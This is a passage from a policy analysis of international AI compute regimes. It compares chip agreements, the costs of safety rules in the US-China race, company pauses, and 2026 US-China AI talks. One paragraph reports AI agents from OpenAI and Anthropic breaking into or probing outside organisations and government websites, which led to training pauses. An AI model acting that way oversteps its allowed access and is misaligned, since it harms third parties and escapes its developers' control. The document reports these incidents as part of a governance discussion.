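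| O'Keefe: Chips for Peace | Prevent catastrophes and share benefits | United States and democratic allies | None; tests for dangerous capabilities | No chips, perhaps no large-scale cloud access | Undecided; needed if its chip industry succeeds |
| Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Make frontier developers act safely | Five chip-producing states | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | No large chip purchases until they comply | Probably outside because of rivalry and espionage; could get chips by complying |
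| Anthropic: stronger-lead scenario | A lead of 12 to 24 months | United States and other democracies | None | Tighter chip controls and action against distillation | Outside as an authoritarian rival; safety talks welcome |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues: compute coalition | Keep democracies ahead | A loose network of democracies | None | Members try to outcompete them | Outside as a strategic rival |
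| Scher and colleagues: draft agreement | Prevent superintelligence | United States and China | Approval from 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | No chip sales; sanctions, then force as a last resort | Joint leader, because a halt would fail without it |

Belfield would build his chip agreement in stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors would then check the records. Later chips would contain security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal. Members would not withhold chips from countries outside the safety agency until the last stage.

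Scher and colleagues also propose stages, but theirs include China from the start. The two governments would declare that neither will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would then tell each other every year about their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. Next, they would test ways to check how chips are used, and they would adopt binding limits only once those checks worked.

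A government could begin both plans at the same time. Scher and colleagues think states can take steps today, including tracking chips, keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. The first two are close to what Belfield wants from the allies. They would also leave inspectors with fewer unrecorded chips to find if China joins later.

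The plans conflict more as time passes. If chips were withheld for years, China would build more factories of its own and have less need for whatever the bloc offered in return for joining. Waiting also makes inspection harder. Huawei's expected output for 2026 alone equals almost half of the 1.8 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments may start building secret data centres as they recognise AI's value.

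An allied regime could deal with this by deciding in advance when it would need to include China. O'Keefe's condition, the success of China's chip industry, is too vague for a treaty. A clearer condition would be the first training run above the regime's threshold on Chinese-made chips. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, that could happen in 2027 if DeepSeek's planned Huawei cluster works. For a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, it happened in June 2026, if Meituan's account of how it trained LongCat-2.0 is true.

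## Whether members stay bound while Chinese developers are not

A regime can fail even if no Chinese developer ever builds anything dangerous, because its members might decide that the rules are letting China win and drop them. This danger depends on what people in member countries believe about the race, which may have little to do with how close China is. They could abandon a rule that barely burdens them, or keep one while a Chinese company catches up unnoticed.

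### What safety rules cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) estimates that safety rules add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. He means laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

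Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and that a large company might spend $25 million. He puts the cost of training GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth at most. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden is complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% overall. He adds another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expects campaigners to ask for next. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, these rules would reduce its effective advantage to about 9.8 times.

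His training cost looks high for a single run. At $2 an hour per H100, the rental price assumed earlier for DeepSeek, a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $4 billion. The tests would then add 0.6%, or 6% with the same tenfold allowance for delay and complexity.

The next table converts extra costs into lost time, meaning how long a developer's compute budget takes to grow enough to absorb them. The calculation assumes that the budget grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the trend for the largest training runs.

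| Extra training cost | American advantage, starting from 10 times | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 5 days |
| 6% | 9.4 times | 2 weeks |
| Ten rules that each add 10% | 3.9 times | 7 to 8 months |

Alexander raises the case in the last row and concedes that such costs could decide a close race. They would erase the whole seven- or eight-month lag measured for Chinese models. A cost of 2% or even 6% would barely reduce that lag.

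Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, agrees with most of Alexander's points but not his conclusion. He thinks a rule burdens a company mainly through the friction it creates inside it. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, and he says they slow the business by far more than that. He also worries that compliance work will put off talented young researchers. A reader replied that most of the strong researchers they knew wanted to build AI with some care, and many had moved to Anthropic.

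Krishnan is right that the time a rule takes matters more than the money it costs, but he doesn't estimate that time. His Facebook example is also weak, since he doesn't measure the slowdown and accepts that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers are worth it. How much a rule slows a company probably depends on when it applies. If testers need a month between training and release, customers wait but researchers can start on the next model. Research may also have to wait if officials take a month to approve each training run before it starts. Alexander's estimate is therefore more convincing for the disclosure and testing laws he discusses than for a regime that licenses training.

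The two also disagree about whether light rules lead to heavier ones. Krishnan expects them to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008 and aviation security did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander argues that the response to the 2001 attacks shows governments overreact to disasters, so a light rule that prevents a disaster may also prevent much heavier regulation.

Alexander and Krishnan also disagree about China's plans. Alexander thinks China accepts being one or two years behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does. In that case, small differences between models matter little. Krishnan doubts that this will last. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, says he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government can redirect money quickly when it sees an opportunity. The measured lag of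 Chinese models is already shorter than Alexander assumed, which supports Krishnan's view.

Alexander's best argument may be his comparison with chip exports. He cites IFP projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it allowed large sales of advanced chips to China. Anyone who opposes safety tests because of China should therefore worry much more about chip sales. Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have worked to loosen export controls. Krishnan also thinks chip embargoes are probably good.

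Safety rules could help the United States compete. Alexander notes that SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and that chips with location checks would be harder to smuggle. Krishnan replies that companies already guard their models closely and that theft doesn't seem to drive Chinese progress.

Neither of them estimates how much ground a pause or a strict cap on training would lose. Alexander sets pauses aside because most people who propose one want China to pause too. If the bloc paused alone, its government members might tolerate losing ground for a few weeks, but they would face growing pressure to end the pause as Chinese models got closer to the bloc's.

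### China as an argument against rules

American politicians already cite China to argue against measures much lighter than a compute regime. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Vice President Vance warned that if America paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The administration's AI Action Plan makes dominance in a global race its main goal. Defence Secretary Hegseth said that moving too slowly on military AI was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style regulation. Technology lobbyists used the same argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

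President Trump has been less consistent. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He also said he would reject rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value, and that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general.)

Vance's warning is about a pause, and it has some merit there. The lobbyists used the same argument against state laws, many of which would delay developers very little. So use of the argument doesn't seem to depend much on how far a rule would slow developers, and a bloc could not protect its regime just by keeping the delays short.

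Bringing China in might not satisfy these opponents either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A government that rejects national rules because China isn't bound, and global rules because they are global, has some other objection to regulation. Chinese membership would help address the concerns of officials who really are worried about losing to China, but not the objections of those who use China as an excuse.

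Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition is not a race, because it has no finish line and a leader's discoveries soon help its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If leads disappear this quickly, the bloc gives up less by slowing down than Vance suggests.

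But the same evidence suggests that a pause without China would be short. Arbel and Tokson's case is also weaker if AI systems start improving themselves, since a small lead might then grow. They doubt the lead would grow, because of diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity.

### What companies did alone

Some companies have slowed down without any promise from China. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models breached outside organisations during tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).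 In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites.

These pauses show that a company will accept a delay of weeks while its competitors, including those in China, keep going. Two weeks is about 6% of a seven- or eight-month lead. But each company was dealing with a failure of its own systems, chose what to stop, and could restart when it liked. Under a binding pause, companies would have to stop because of a danger that hadn't yet appeared, and stay stopped even after they thought they had fixed their own problems.

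Employees' July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for a broader, international effort. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk publicly agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. VOA reports that Wang urged researchers to depart from the "default path".

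An executive risks little by agreeing in public. It would mean more if these companies supported a law that they couldn't later drop on their own. The White House accord that several of them signed on 29 September is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

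A June executive order also lets developers voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, and it rules out compulsory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). So the United States, the bloc's likely leader, has not yet bound its own developers at the federal level.

### An alliance for supply chains

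All five governments that Belfield's chip agreement requires are already involved in some way in Pax Silica, an American-led group. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan and South Korea were early members. The Netherlands joined in June 2026 with nine others, bringing the total to 24 signatories, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

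But they have not agreed to any safety rules. The founding declaration isn't binding, and the June summit produced a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Tanner and colleagues also describe a planned system for recording where chips and minerals come from, which would start with Panama's ports and customs. The system is meant to speed up shipments, but a safety regime could use similar records to track chips.

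Members don't agree on how to treat China. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that people around the Trump administration variously see China as a customer, a competitor and the United States' greatest adversary, and that the eventual policy will affect which allies want to take part.

A new president, or allies who feel badly treated by the United States, can also be enough to undo a regime. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a three-tier licensing system for AI chips. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the second tier, and objected to the idea that they should stay at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration later withdrew the system, and it also revoked Biden's order on reporting large training runs. Both measures ended well before any Chinese developer had overtaken the American frontier.

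### Talks with Beijing

China and the United States have started to talk about AI risks, but their commitments are still vague. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of wider trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. The two governments agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

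United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, later gave the date as 27 November. Whether the meeting took place remains unconfirmed.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared tests would suit a regime for safe conduct without requiring either side to reveal how it trains its models. The incident channel is less developed. A week after Bessent spoke, it was still not public who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

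Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. According to the same article, Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. The agreement Bessent described would cover far more operations, if Beijing understands it the same way.

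In public, China sounds more eager to cooperate than the United States does. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) reports that, in China's account of their September meeting, Xi offered to continue the dialogue and work together against misuse. China is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. Chinese officials describe it mainly as a way to cooperate on innovation.

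None of these statements offers to limit training or to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. While Trump rejects global regulation, Xi risks little by speaking in favour of safety, because nobody is asking him to sign anything. An American offer of mutual limits would be a much better test of what China wants. Alexander adds that Chinese officials are also debating whether they can prioritise safety without losing to America. A bloc that bound its own developers first would give the cautious side in Beijing an example to cite.

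The two governments have kept discussing AI safety during a dispute over chips. The United States tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition, in which America "must stay ahead". It is much less certain that the two governments could negotiate limits on training during such a dispute, since China might see those limits as another way to keep it behind.

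### Keeping members in a binding regime

No bloc has tried a binding safety regime for compute, so all of this evidence is indirect. Voluntary pauses probably understate what companies would accept under a law, because a law would also hold back their American competitors. In the race model, this restraint on competitors is how a regime can make the leaders safer even without China. But a law would last longer and cost companies more than anything they have tried, which would give its opponents a stronger case. In 2026, the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in its binding AI rules by 16 months.

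The members' patience would matter most for a regime aimed at prevention. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Even if chip shortages kept Chinese developers far behind for the first few years, American voters and companies would have to keep believing, through several elections, that those developers were far behind, while giving up whatever benefits they expected from more advanced AI. Testing rules are much less demanding, and members could probably accept them for a long time if politicians didn't exaggerate the burden.

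The bloc could make early exits less likely by agreeing in advance when its limits would loosen, for example after a Chinese training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A government worried about Chinese progress could then wait for that event instead of leaving over a rumour. Companies that wanted the limits to end would have a reason to exaggerate what China had built, so someone else would need to judge the evidence.
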